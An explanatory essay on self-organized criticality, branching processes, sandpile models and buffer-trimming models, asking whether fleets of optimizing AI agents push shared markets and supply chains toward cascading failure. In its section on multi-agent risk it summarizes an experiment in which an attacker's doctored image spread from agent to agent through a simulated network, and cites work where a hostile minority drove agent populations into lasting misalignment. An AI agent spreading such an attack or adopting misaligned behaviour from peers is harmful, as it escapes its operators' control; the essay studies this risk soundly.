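# Self-organized criticality and cascading failure among optimizing AI agents

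## The claim and the concepts it rests on

Self-organized criticality is the tendency of some systems to drift, without anyone tuning them, to a point where a small disturbance can set off a chain reaction of any size. The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 is an example of a chain reaction among automated sellers. Prices fell after Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, and the exchanges' software began selling the holdings of traders who had bought with borrowed money. Each forced sale lowered prices further, which triggered the next sale. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* describes this sequence step by step.

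CoinShares, an asset manager, puts the forced sales at $19 billion and Bitcoin's fall at more than 14%. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's account of the same night, reports that at least 1.6 million accounts were liquidated and that the main cause is disputed. The trigger was also large, so the crash is an example of a chain reaction but doesn't prove that the market had drifted to a critical point beforehand. A newer question is whether large numbers of AI agents, each pursuing its own objective, push the systems they share toward such a point. Answering it requires some exact terms.

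### Agents, buffers and cascades

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to pursue an objective. The exchanges' liquidation software barely qualifies, since its only rule is to sell when the collateral behind a position falls below a set level. An AI agent is an agent built on a learned model, such as a large language model that can plan, use tools and place orders. A shared system is one that all the agents use and affect, such as a market, a power grid, a supply chain or a pool of servers.

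Local optimization means that each agent improves its own measure of success without counting the effect on the others. For example, a trader who borrows more to buy more keeps the extra profit if prices rise, but the extra forced selling hits everyone in the market if they fall. The trader has given up a buffer, which is spare time, stock, capital or capacity that absorbs a disturbance before it reaches others. The trader's buffer is the gap between the current price and the price at which the exchange forces a sale. A factory's buffer is the parts in its warehouse, and a railway's is the slack in its timetable.

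A cascade is a chain of failures or reactions in which each one can trigger more. If a thousand trading agents sell in the same second because they have all read the same headline, that is a common response rather than a cascade, because no sale triggered another. The two are easy to confuse from outside, and October 2025 probably contained both, since the tariff news reached everyone at once and the forced sales then triggered more. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical monograph on AI agents in finance, models them as separate terms: a sudden jump that hits all agents together, and a self-exciting process in which each event raises the rate of further ones. In the monograph's model, the architecture of a fleet of agents governs how far a fault spreads from one agent to the next, but only preventing the fault or removing the common exposure lowers the risk they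 all share.

The sizes of cascades often follow a power law, in which the frequency of events falls as a fixed power of their size, so very large events are rare but not negligible. Earthquakes are the usual example. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) gives the rule of thumb that for every 100 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, a region has about 10 of magnitude 4 or more and one of magnitude 5 or more. Each step up in magnitude means about 32 times the energy. Human heights cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average, but earthquake energy has no such typical value. Its power law is so heavy in large events that the theoretical mean is infinite. In practice, the average of any record depends mostly on its few largest events, so a long calm record is weak evidence about the worst that can happen.

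### The branching process

The simplest mathematical model of a cascade is the branching process. Francis Galton and Henry Watson worked on it in Victorian England to study how prominent families die out, and scientists at Los Alamos used the same mathematics for nuclear chain reactions. The process begins with one event, which directly triggers a random number of further events. Each of those triggers a random number more, and so on, with every event acting independently of the rest.

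The branching ratio, R, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. If each event can reach n others and triggers each of them with probability p, then R = n × p. Denser connections raise R by increasing n, and thinner buffers raise it by increasing p.

The mean size of a cascade depends on R. The initial event triggers R events on average, those trigger R² in total, and so on, so the mean number of events, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …. When R is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − R). The mean cascade has 2 events at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9, and 100 at R = 0.99, so a small increase in R has a much larger effect when R is already close to 1. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) cites an estimate of R of about 0.9 for price changes among firms, where one firm's repricing pushes its customers to reprice. By the formula, each spontaneous price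 change would lead to nine others on average.

The mean alone doesn't show how much cascades vary in size. Corral and Font-Clos derive the full distribution of cascade sizes for a case where every event has two chances to trigger another, each succeeding with probability p, so that R = 2p. Just below the critical point, the frequency of large cascades of size S falls roughly as S^(−3/2) up to a cutoff, and much faster beyond it. The cutoff is near 1/(1 − R)² events, or about 100 events at R = 0.9 and 10,000 at R = 0.99. Between those two values of R, the mean grows tenfold and the largest plausible cascade grows a hundredfold.

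At R = 1, the critical point, the cutoff disappears and the power law S^(−3/2) extends to all large sizes. Every cascade still ends eventually, but the mean size is infinite. In the two-chance model, half of all cascades stop within four events, while about one in ninety reaches 10,000. Such a system would produce long stretches of trivial incidents and then, with no unusual cause, an enormous one. The exponent is 3/2 not only in the two-chance model but whenever the number of directly triggered events has a finite variance. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) gives an exponent between 3/2 and 2 for cases where a few events trigger so many others that the variance is infinite. A network in which very many agents depend on one hub could be such a case.

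Above R = 1 there is a positive chance that the cascade never stops. Let x be the probability that a cascade dies out. It dies out if each of the two chances either fails, with probability 1 − p, or succeeds and starts a smaller cascade that dies out, with probability p × x. Therefore x = (1 − p + px)², and the solution below 1 is x = ((1 − p)/p)². At R = 1.1, p is 0.55 and x is about 0.67, so a single event has about a one-in-three chance of starting a cascade that never stops. In a real system, such a cascade stops only when it has reached everything it can reach.

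The table gives results for the two-chance model, calculated from these formulas.

| Branching ratio R | Mean cascade size | Chance that one event leads to a cascade of 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 | infinite | 1.1% |
| 1.01 | infinite | 4% |
| 1.1 | infinite | 33% |

The chance of a very large cascade rises steeply around R = 1 but does not jump there. A system at R = 0.99 is already dangerous, and one at R = 1.01 will look calm most of the time. In practice, whether a system is within a few hundredths of its critical point therefore matters much more than whether it is exactly at that point.

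The model is crude in ways that matter for agents. It treats R as constant, but a real cascade may use up buffers as it spreads, which would raise R, or make agents more cautious, which would lower it. The model also leaves out common response. Above all, it doesn't explain why R should be anywhere near 1. Self-organized criticality is the claim that the system's own dynamics move R to this critical point, or back to it repeatedly, much as a pile of sand under a steady trickle of grains steepens until it slides.

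### The argument in five premises

The claim about AI agents is that their local optimization drives the system toward a critical state, as trickling sand does to a sandpile. Concluding from this that the danger is serious requires five premises.

1. Agents cut buffers that cost them something.
2. Those buffers also protect others, so cutting them raises the branching ratio of the shared system.
3. Nothing stops the process until the system is near or past its critical point.
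4. AI agents strengthen the process through their speed, their number, their dense connections and their similarity to one another.
5. The resulting cascades do grave harm.

The first three premises do not mention AI and would apply to any population of optimizers. An example with invented numbers shows how they fit together. Suppose that when one agent fails, the failure reaches 20 others, each with enough slack to survive 96 times out of 100. Then R is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and the mean cascade has 5 events. If every agent trims its slack until it survives 95.5 times out of 100, R is 0.9 and the mean is 10. At 95 times out of 100, R is 1 and the mean is infinite. Each agent's chance of failing in a given incident has risen by only one percentage point. The lower costs may well justify that increase for the agent, and an agent looking only at its own accounts cannot tell that the system has become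 critical.

Premise 1 can fail where an agent bears most of the loss from its own failure and keeps its buffer out of self-interest. The argument depends most on premise 3. Many things might halt the trimming early, such as legal minimums for capital or reserve capacity, insurers who charge more for thin margins, or agents that learn from small failures and restore their slack. If the trimming stops at R = 0.7, the system never becomes critical. A weaker warning could still hold, because a system that moves from 0.5 to 0.9 and stops there has cascades five times larger on average, but that is a different claim from self-organized criticality and calls for less drastic measures.

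The four properties in premise 4 affect the model differently. Dense connection raises n, the number of others that a failure can reach. Similarity raises p, because an input that makes one agent fail will probably make a copy of it fail too. It also produces common responses in which no agent triggers another. Adding agents leaves R unchanged if each still has the same number of neighbours, but it raises the maximum size of a cascade. Speed by itself does not change R, because R counts events and not seconds. It does shorten the time in which a person could intervene, and human intervention is one of the brakes that premise 3 rules out.

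On premise 5, the size of a cascade does not determine how much harm it does. A cascade of ten thousand small price revisions may hurt nobody, while one that cuts power to ten thousand homes in winter is an emergency. Crypto markets partly recovered even after the October crash, which SKrypto ranks as their largest loss by value.

### Who has advanced which parts

Economists came to the idea by asking why national output swings a good deal from year to year. If shocks to separate industries are independent, they should cancel out in a large economy. Per Bak, a physicist who helped originate the theory of self-organized criticality, proposed an answer with Kan Chen, José Scheinkman and Michael Woodford in *Aggregate Fluctuations from Independent Sectoral Shocks* (1993). They argued that small shocks fail to cancel when firms depend on particular suppliers and it also pays to produce in batches,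 and that neither condition is enough alone.

In the model of *Self-Organized Criticality and Economic Fluctuations* (Scheinkman and Woodford, 1994), firms occupy a grid, and each buys from two firms in the row below and sells to two in the row above. Each makes two units at a time and keeps at most one in stock, which is optimal under the model's assumed costs. When an order for one unit reaches a firm that has one in stock, the firm ships it and the chain of orders ends. A firm with nothing in stock has to produce a batch, so it sends an order to each of its two suppliers, which may have to do the same. In a large economy, the probability that one order sets off production of size y or greater falls only as y^(−1/3), more slowly than the y^(−1/2) of the critical branching process. The pattern of inventories settles into this critical state without any careful choice of parameters.

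This model has a population of local optimizers whose shared system organizes itself to a critical point, so it can fairly be called the ancestor of the five-premise argument. But it supports less of that argument than one might expect. The firms never trim their buffers over time, because the stock rule stays the same, and what spreads through the grid is a burst of production, not a disaster. *Sandpile Economics* (2026), which continues this line of work, attributes to a later book by Bak (1996) the much broader claim that complex adaptive systems generally tend toward self-organized criticality. If that were right, premise 3 would hold almost everywhere.

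The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud makes a narrower case and gives a reason for the drift. Stocks of parts are costly, so competition keeps pushing firms to reduce them, and the same pressure works on the slack in train timetables and airline schedules and on the capital buffers of banks. In the 2026 review, Bouchaud describes a cycle in which operators cut their buffers until a major breakdown, regulators step in, and the cutting begins again. Decades earlier, the economist Hyman Minsky similarly argued that calm periods in finance breed risk-taking. Bouchaud's account is the clearest statement of premises 1 to 3 in the literature on economies, but he concedes that enough diversity among suppliers can remove the fragile regime from the supply-chain model entirely, so premise 3 depends on design and is not a law. He also writes that there is "no smoking gun", because the data do not yet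 establish that economies generate their own crises in this way, although the models establish that they could.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the fullest statement of premise 4. Its chapter on network effects covers how existing networks may change as AI systems replace people at the nodes. Networks may grow larger because software is easy to copy, faster because AI systems send information and act more quickly than people do, and denser because a general-purpose agent can deal with many more kinds of partner. The agents are also likely to be similar, because only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and many agents will probably run on those few models and share their flaws.

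Hammond and colleagues support this with experiments on language models, two of which differ in how the failure spreads. In work by Gu and others, a single doctored image spread from agent to agent through a simulated network of up to one million, and the number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. This indicates a branching ratio above 1, with the number of compromised agents multiplying every round. Because an attacker designed the image to spread, the result shows that networks of agents can carry a runaway cascade, but not whether they tend toward one on their own. In the other experiment, which Hammond and colleagues ran themselves, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. Errors accumulated along each chain of rewrites without branching, and the share of factual questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from the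 text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

Their chapter on destabilizing dynamics is closer to critical points. It treats a population of adaptive agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how the agents' strategies change over time, with parameters such as the learning rate. Such systems can fall into endless cycles or into feedback loops, for which the main example is the flash crash of 2010. They can also become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to wholly different outcomes. In theoretical models of learning agents, chaos can become the norm as the number of agents grows. Chaos would not confirm self-organized criticality because, as Bouchaud points out, a system can be chaotic far from any critical point, and one should not then expect power laws.

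Crossing R = 1 is most like a phase transition, which Hammond and colleagues define as an abrupt change in the behaviour of a whole system after a small external change, such as the arrival of new agents. For example, when learning agents play simple games, a change in how much they explore can alter the number and stability of the game's equilibria. In this account the trigger is external, whereas self-organized criticality requires the agents' own conduct to supply it. The report's examples of phase transitions come from small games and the training of single models, not from deployed systems. Hammond and colleagues also knew of no observations of chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of early 2025.

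Researchers have since found tipping points in experiments. *WolfSociety* (2026), a study of harmful agents in simulated financial societies, cites work from the same year in which a hostile minority pushed a population of communicating agents into lasting misalignment. It also cites work in which outcomes worsened as the population grew. Regulators have also raised the concern about similarity. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden as saying that agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress".

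*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling fleets of AI agents inside companies, makes the full claim and applies self-organized criticality to AI agents by name. It draws on general theory, which holds that coupled systems drift toward states where small perturbations trigger avalanches of all sizes, and treats this as directly relevant to such fleets. It also cites experiments on a different question, in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents developed shared conventions and collective biases that no single agent had. These experiments show that such agents strongly influence one another, which any cascade would require, but they included no buffers or failures and did not estimate R.

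## What self-organized criticality is, and how to recognize it

*The CASE Framework* takes a theory that began with a computer model of a sandpile and applies it to AI agents. *Self-Organized Criticality* (Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1987) offered the model as an explanation of 1/f noise, a slow, irregular fluctuation in signals as different as the current through a resistor, the flow of the Nile and the brightness of stars. Few researchers now use the model for that purpose, but it remains important because it reaches a critical point without anyone setting its parameters to special values.

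### The sandpile model

The pile is a square grid, L cells wide, and each cell holds a whole number of grains. The model follows four rules.

1. One grain lands on a random cell.
2. Any cell with four or more grains topples, which means that it loses four grains and each of its four neighbours gains one.
3. A cell at the edge of the grid lacks a neighbour on at least one side, and the grain for that side falls off the grid for good.
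4. Toppling continues until every cell has three grains or fewer, and only then does the next grain land.

An avalanche is all the topplings that follow from one added grain, and its size is the number of topplings. The table shows one avalanche step by step on a three-by-three grid.

| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Grains that fall off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting grid | 2 3 1 | 3 3 2 | 1 2 3 | 0 |
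| A grain lands on the centre | 2 3 1 | 3 4 2 | 1 2 3 | 0 |
| The centre topples | 2 4 1 | 4 0 3 | 1 3 3 | 0 |
| The top middle cell topples | 3 0 2 | 4 1 3 | 1 3 3 | 1 |
| The left middle cell topples | 4 0 2 | 0 2 3 | 2 3 3 | 1 |
| The top left corner topples | 0 1 2 | 1 2 3 | 2 3 3 | 2 |

The avalanche has size 4, and 17 of the 21 grains remain. After the centre toppled, two cells had four grains at once. The order in which they topple does not affect the final grid. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) describes this property for all models of this type.

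The number of topplings depends on where the grain lands. On the same starting grid, a grain dropped on any of the five cells holding one or two grains would have caused no topplings. A grain dropped on the bottom right corner would have caused one, and a grain dropped on the top middle or left middle cell would have caused four.

### How the pile reaches its critical point

On an empty grid, the first grains accumulate. Avalanches begin as the cells fill up, and the average number of grains per cell rises until the avalanches carry grains over the edge as fast as new ones land. On a large grid, the average then stays close to 17/8, or 2.125. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) reports that this value was a conjecture until a proof appeared in 2012.

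The average is the pile's control parameter, a quantity that determines whether a system is below, at or above its critical point. A magnet's control parameter is its temperature, which an experimenter has to set. In the sandpile, the avalanches regulate the average. When it is high, avalanches tend to be large and to reach the edge, which lowers it. When it is low, avalanches are small and few grains leave, so new grains raise it again. This feedback holds the average closer to one value on a larger grid.

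Only the size of the grid limits the avalanches. Every added grain must eventually leave over the edge, and grains move only when cells topple. On average they spread like random walkers, which need about L² steps to travel L cells. On a grid L cells wide, the mean avalanche size therefore grows in proportion to L², so doubling the width quadruples it. On an infinite grid the mean would be infinite, as it is in a branching process at R = 1.

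A system can be critical without every part being near its limit. Cells in the critical sandpile hold an average of 2.125 grains, well below the four at which a cell topples, and many can safely take another grain. A population of agents could likewise be at its critical point while most of them still had slack, so inspecting individual buffers would not be enough to tell whether the population was critical.

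Watkins and colleagues identify three ingredients in models of this kind: interactions with a threshold, avalanches, and a slow build-up followed by a fast release. The threshold allows stress to accumulate without visible effect. The slow build-up keeps avalanches separate, because each one finishes before the next grain lands. Some physicists have objected that this is a hidden form of tuning, because it requires holding back each grain until the pile is still.

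In markets and server pools, new orders and tasks keep arriving during a cascade because nothing holds them back. These systems come close to the sandpile only if their cascades are much faster than the changes in their buffers. A market where traders build up debt over months and unwind it within an hour would qualify, but a server pool whose spare capacity changes by the minute might not.

### Settling at the critical point or sweeping through it

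The sandpile settles at its critical point. In the 2024 review, Bouchaud gives an epidemic as a more familiar example. When R, the average number of people each patient infects, is above 1, cases multiply, and people wear masks and keep their distance until R falls. As cases decline, people relax and R rises again. R may therefore stay close to 1, where people control the disease with as few restrictions as possible.

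Other systems pass through the critical point and then collapse. In Bouchaud's model, a pile steepens at a constant rate, so R climbs steadily from 0. Grains start rolling at random moments, and each one can set off a cascade. While R is below 1, the cascades are too small to change the shape of the pile. Above 1, each rolling grain has a probability of R − 1 of starting a landslide that flattens the pile. R then returns to 0 and starts climbing again. Bouchaud's economic cycle of buffer-cutting, breakdown and regulation follows the same pattern.

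A record of cascades from such a pile includes events from every stage of the climb. Near the critical point, the frequency of cascades of size S at a given R is proportional to S^(−3/2) × exp(−(1 − R)² × S), and the exponential factor produces the cutoff. Because R climbs at a constant rate, the pile spends equal time at every value of R up to 1, and nearly as much just above it. The frequency in the whole record is therefore proportional to the integral of this expression over R.

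The exponential factor is close to 1 only when R is within about 1/√S of the critical point, and it is practically zero further away. Integrating over R therefore multiplies S^(−3/2) by a factor proportional to 1/√S, which gives S^(−2).

A cascade of 10,000 events requires R to be ten times closer to the critical point than a cascade of 100 does, and the pile spends only a tenth as much time that close. In a system that stays at R = 1, cascades of at least 10,000 events are a tenth as common as cascades of at least 100, but in the sweeping pile they are about a hundredth as common.

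The S^(−2) law does not cover the landslides. They are all about as large as the pile, so they form a separate group of events, which some researchers call dragon kings. Every climb in R ends in exactly one landslide. Suppose that 10,000 grains start rolling while R climbs from 0 to 1. By Bouchaud's equations, the pile typically collapses at an R of about 1.01, and about one cascade in 10,000 is a landslide. If the pile contains a million grains, an analyst who knew only the smaller cascades and extended the S^(−2) law to that size would expect roughly one in a million, underestimating the frequency of total collapse about a hundredfold.

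Bouchaud counts sweeping as a form of self-organized criticality, while Watkins and colleagues list it as an alternative explanation because the system only passes through its critical point. The difference in risk matters more than the label. A system that settles at its critical point is about equally dangerous at all times, whereas one that sweeps through it is safe just after a collapse and grows more dangerous until the next. A long calm period is therefore a sign of rising danger only in a system that sweeps.

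Rainfall is a measured example. Watkins and colleagues discuss work by Peters and Neelin (2006), who treated the density of water vapour in the atmosphere as the control parameter. Rainfall increases abruptly at a certain density and varies most near that density, as expected at a critical point. The atmosphere is often near that density but does not stay exactly there, because evaporation pushes it above and showers bring it back below. It behaves more like the sweeping pile than the sandpile model, though without a complete collapse each time.

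### Disputes about the theory

No agreed set of conditions guarantees self-organized criticality. Watkins and colleagues define it by its observable features: cascades that follow a power law cut off only by the size of the system, power-law correlations in space and time, and apparent self-tuning to a critical point. They conjecture that the three ingredients always produce these features, but concede that the list of ingredients may be incomplete. A well-known forest-fire model, for example, is supposed to show self-organized criticality but lacks the expected scaling.

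Even in the original sandpile, no single power law fits avalanches of all sizes. In Marković and Gros's simulations, the frequency of avalanches of size S falls roughly as S^(−1.15) for small avalanches and S^(−1.31) for large ones. S. S. Manna's variant, in which a toppling cell distributes its grains at random, behaves much more consistently. The core idea is therefore sound in at least some models, but a system that looks like a sandpile may still lack clean critical behaviour.

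Real piles depend on details that the model omits. Experiments with sand found no robust power law. Frette and colleagues (1996) found one in rice, but only for very elongated grains, not for rounder ones. Frigg (2003), in *Self-organised criticality*, traces the difference to inertia. Rounder grains keep moving once they start, whereas grains in the model stop at once, and adding inertia to the model destroys its criticality. Grain shape can therefore decide whether a power law appears, and AI agents differ from one another far more than grains do, so their behaviour is hard to predict from the general theory.

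In the earthquake model of Olami, Feder and Christensen (1992), a block of the earth's crust that slips passes only part of its stress to its neighbours, and the rest disappears. Olami and colleagues presented the model as critical despite these losses, and physicists have since disputed whether it is critical or only close. The sandpile loses grains only at the edge, and Marković and Gros regard such local conservation as necessary for true self-organized criticality in sandpile models. Disturbances among agents lose strength as they spread, as in the earthquake model, for example when a buyer absorbs a forced sale or a program stops repeating a failed request. By Marković and Gros's standard, such a system could have very large cascades without being critical.

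Frigg, a philosopher of science, concludes that self-organized criticality is a few mathematical models rather than a theory in the usual sense. It has no general physical principles to apply to each new case, as thermodynamics does with the conservation of energy. Instead, researchers reinterpret the models' terms, so that grains become stress in the earth's crust or species in an ecosystem. Bak himself remarked that a model of evolution could become an earthquake model "simply by a change in terminology". In Frigg's view, the modeled systems share only a formal analogy, and researchers have to show separately for each application that the model captures what happens in the real system.

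The evolution model shows that a model can give the right statistics for the wrong reasons. At each step the species with the lowest fitness dies out, and new species with random fitness replace it and its two neighbours. The model reproduces a power law of extinctions like the one in the fossil record, but Frigg objects that natural selection does not replace species at random. Frigg still considers such models useful, because building one leads researchers to questions they might not otherwise ask.

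The same objection applies to *The CASE Framework*'s inference from general theory to fleets of AI agents. The theory is a reason to investigate cascades among agents, but showing that the agents approach a critical point would require measuring their thresholds, their connections and how disturbances die out among them. Watkins and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the theory than Frigg, also write that the hard evidence comes mostly from computer models. They name earthquakes, solar flares and rainfall as possible natural examples and consider it almost certain that self-organized criticality is not ubiquitous.

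### Why a power law is not enough

Most claims to have found self-organized criticality outside a computer rest on a power law in event sizes. The original theory was about correlations, meaning how strongly activity in one place and moment is related to activity far away or much later. According to Watkins and colleagues, correlations are hard to measure, so researchers measured event sizes instead, and over the years many forgot that event sizes were a substitute. Some sandpile models in which grains move in only one direction have a power law of avalanche sizes but no spatial correlations.

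A power law is also hard to confirm. The traditional method is to plot frequency against size on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) plotted samples of 100 values from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve), and all three looked roughly straight.

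In a stricter procedure, an analyst first estimates the exponent and the smallest size from which the power law holds. The analyst then generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted law, fits each one in the same way, and counts how many deviate from their own fit by more than the real data do from theirs. If no more than one in ten does, the analyst rejects the power law. Otherwise, the analyst compares its fit with those of other distributions.

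Clauset and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had linked to power laws. It ruled out a pure power law for seven of them, including Californian earthquakes and American wildfires. The other 17 passed, but the evidence was convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, because a log-normal distribution fitted most of the others about as well. For example, only 59 of the 211 American blackouts recorded from 1984 to 2002 were large enough for the fitted power law to apply, and the tests could not firmly exclude even an exponential distribution, under which enormous blackouts would be practically impossible.

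People have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter wrote in *Science* in 2012 that the overwhelming majority of the reported power laws had failed. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Rah Power Laws* that support was less than moderate in only three cases. His count matches the ratings by Clauset and colleagues, who found good support for one data set, moderate support for ten and none for three. For the remaining ten, they found support only for a power law with a cutoff. Shalizi replied to Hanson that the cutoff suppresses the gigantic events that people fear. Hanson was right that power laws fared better than Stumpf and Porter suggested, but Shalizi's point matters more for estimating the risk of a disaster.

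Even a well-confirmed power law has several possible causes. Adding up many independent quantities with heavy tails, where extreme values are fairly common, generally produces one. Highly optimized tolerance, in which a system's design is suited to the disturbances its designers expected, can also produce one. The power law may also come from outside disturbances that already follow one. Physicists who suspected self-organized criticality in the magnetic disturbances that accompany the aurora found similar statistics in the solar wind that drives them, and have since debated how much of the pattern arises near the Earth.

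For AI agents, the most important alternative is the coherent noise model, which Marković and Gros classify as non-critical. In this model, stresses of varying strength hit all agents at once. Each agent that cannot withstand the stress fails, and a new one with a random tolerance replaces it. The agents do not affect one another, so the branching ratio is zero, yet the number of simultaneous failures can follow a power law over a wide range. Similar AI agents that respond alike to shared stresses could therefore leave a record that looks critical.

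### Evidence that would establish it

A convincing case for self-organized criticality among agents would need three kinds of evidence in addition to a power law.

1. A measured control parameter. Researchers would have to find a quantity, such as the average buffer or the branching ratio, and show that cascades change abruptly at a particular value of it, as rainfall does at a particular density of water vapour.
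2. A drift toward the critical value. The quantity should move there from different starting points, and return after a disturbance, while nobody adjusts it. In a system that sweeps, it should repeatedly approach the critical value, cross it and fall back.
3. Cutoffs that grow with the size of the system. In Marković and Gros's simulations, doubling the width of the sandpile makes the largest avalanches about seven times larger. If a system of agents stays at R = 0.9 instead, the cutoff is the same whether it has a thousand agents or a million.

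## How local optimization can bring a system to its critical point

Agents can cause a drift toward a critical point only if pursuing their own objectives moves the control parameter. Researchers have modeled three ways this could happen. Agents may wear away buffers that protect others, crowd into a market until its profits disappear, or cancel the predictable signals that guide their actions. The first mechanism follows premises 1 to 3 directly, while the other two support premise 3 without involving buffers.

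### Delays and the critical buffer

*Timeliness criticality in complex systems* (Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues, 2023) models what happens when time buffers shrink. The model applies to any system in which tasks wait for other tasks, such as a railway where a train can't leave until its crew arrives on another train. It calculates each task's delay in three steps, where B is the time buffer.

1. Take the longest delay among the tasks it waits for.
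2. Subtract B, and replace a negative result with zero.
3. Add a fresh random delay for the task's own mishaps.

Suppose a train waits for three others, which are 1, 2 and 5 minutes late, and a stuck door delays it by another minute. With a buffer of 6 minutes, the timetable absorbs even the longest of the three delays, and the train leaves 1 minute late. With a buffer of 3 minutes, 2 minutes of the longest delay remain, and the train leaves 3 minutes late. Those 3 minutes, less any buffers, pass to the trains that wait for it.

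Moran and colleagues solved the model for a very large number of tasks, each waiting for K others chosen at random at each step. If fresh delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of one minute, the critical buffer B_c is the solution above 1 of K × B_c × e^(1 − B_c) = 1. For K = 5, B_c is 3.99 minutes. Delays die out if the buffer B is larger than B_c, but if it is smaller, the average delay grows by B_c − B minutes at every step.

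The formula can be understood in terms of branching. Over t steps, a task depends on K^t chains of earlier tasks, and the worst chain determines its delay. A chain's delay exceeds the buffers only if its fresh delays average more than B minutes per step, and the probability of that falls roughly as (B × e^(1 − B))^t. The expected number of such chains is therefore multiplied by about K × B × e^(1 − B) at each step. This factor corresponds to the branching ratio R, and the critical buffer is the one that makes it equal to 1. The table gives its value for K = 5.

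| Buffer B (minutes) | Growth factor per step | What happens to the average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | settles |
| 5 | 0.46 | settles |
| 4 | 0.996 | settles, but only just |
| 3.5 | 1.44 | grows by 0.49 minutes per step |
| 3 | 2.03 | grows by 0.99 minutes per step |

Each minute that operators cut roughly doubles the factor. Cutting from 6 minutes to 5 is harmless, but cutting from 5 to 4 brings the network to its critical point.

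The critical buffer also depends on how many inputs each task has. By the same formula, it is 1 minute for one input, 2.7 for two, 4.9 for ten and 7.6 for a hundred. A system can therefore cross its critical point without anyone trimming its buffers, because its tasks come to depend on more of the others. In simulations with 10,000 tasks and K = 5, the critical buffer was about 3.67 minutes, below the 3.99 minutes the formula gives, so a growing network needs slightly more slack.

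Just above the critical buffer, delays come in long waves. In one simulation with seven inputs per task and a buffer less than 0.2% above the critical value, the average delay stayed above the buffer for 24,582 consecutive steps. With five inputs per task, halving the distance to the critical buffer more than triples the mean size of a wave.

Moran and colleagues also ran the model on recorded contacts among high-school pupils and among office workers, as stand-ins for real schedules. They again found a critical buffer, smaller than in the regular networks. Because the delays were simulated, the result indicates that the critical point persists in irregular networks, but not that any actual railway or supply chain has one. Testing that would require detailed data on firms' inventories, and most existing data are proprietary or too coarse. Moran and colleagues suggest that distributed computing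 and task scheduling may behave in the same way. AI agents that wait for one another's output would be an example.

### Why operators keep trimming

In the delay model, only the researchers change the buffer. In the 2024 review, Bouchaud argues separately that incentives lead operators to push it toward the critical value, B_c, because a cut made while the buffer is well above B_c leads only to small, occasional disruptions, which operators take as permission to cut again.

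The model's mathematics helps to explain why operators would notice so little. Even at the critical buffer, long delays at any single task remain exponentially rare, and a task's delay at one step is almost unrelated to its delay a few steps later. The long waves appear in the average delay across the whole network, which an operator responsible for one part may never see.

Minsky's account of financial crises is the forerunner of this argument. In the summary given in *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* (Moran, Pijpers and colleagues, 2023), regulators restrict risk-taking after a crash, and the restrictions make people feel safer. Once the memory of the crash fades, the safeguards look like needless costs and are gradually removed, which leads to the next crisis.

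The same article describes a railway failure that roughly matched the delay model's predictions. Early on 3 February 2012, winter weather caused scattered delays across the Dutch network. The delays worsened all day, until the operators could no longer keep track of the network and a large part of it shut down. The weather had hit many places at once, so common response contributed, and the case doesn't show whether earlier trimming had brought the timetable near a critical point.

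Firms also rebuild buffers. After the Covid-19 pandemic and the outbreak of the war in Ukraine, some moved production closer to home and added suppliers. According to the article, another long period of calm could reverse this.

Even operators who are not complacent may trim their buffers. In the delay model, an operator who cuts one minute of buffer saves that minute at every step, but the operator's own task starts a minute later only at steps where the worst inherited delay exceeds the buffer. When buffers are far above the critical point, such steps are rare, so the cut can leave the operator better off, especially since the operator ignores the lateness passed on to others. Below the critical point, delays grow until they affect nearly every step. Adding buffer time then benefits any operator for whom a minute of delay is worse than a minute of buffer.

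If operators still gain by cutting buffers just above the critical point, these two incentives together would hold the system at that point, and self-organized criticality would follow from ordinary self-interest. If punctuality is valuable enough, operators stop cutting before they reach the critical point, and premise 3 fails. The outcome depends on the relative costs of buffers and delays, which the delay model leaves out. This omission is the weakest part of the argument from buffers.

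### Inventories and alternative suppliers

Supply chains have the same structure, with stocks of parts in place of minutes. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which every firm needs several inputs, none of which can replace another, so the scarcest input limits its output. Each firm's productivity fluctuates randomly and independently of the others. A supplier that cannot fill all its orders divides what it has among its customers in proportion to the size of their orders.

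Firms protect themselves with a stock of inputs of size κ. At κ = 0 a firm orders only what it needs for the next period, and at κ = 2 it could keep producing for three periods without deliveries. For each strength of the productivity shocks there is a critical κ. Total output fluctuates around a steady level above this value, but below it shortages spread from firm to firm until production collapses everywhere and never recovers.

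Swings in total output become very large near the boundary, even though the shocks to individual firms stay the same. In the main simulations, the swings grow roughly as one over the square root of the distance to the critical shock strength, so they become about ten times larger when that distance is a hundred times smaller. Martin and colleagues propose that this explains why large economies fluctuate so much when most shocks are small and local.

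A conventional stability test would not detect the danger, because it does not set off the chains of shortages that cause the collapse. If all firms' output falls slightly below the steady level at once, it recovers, even in the regime where the economy eventually collapses.

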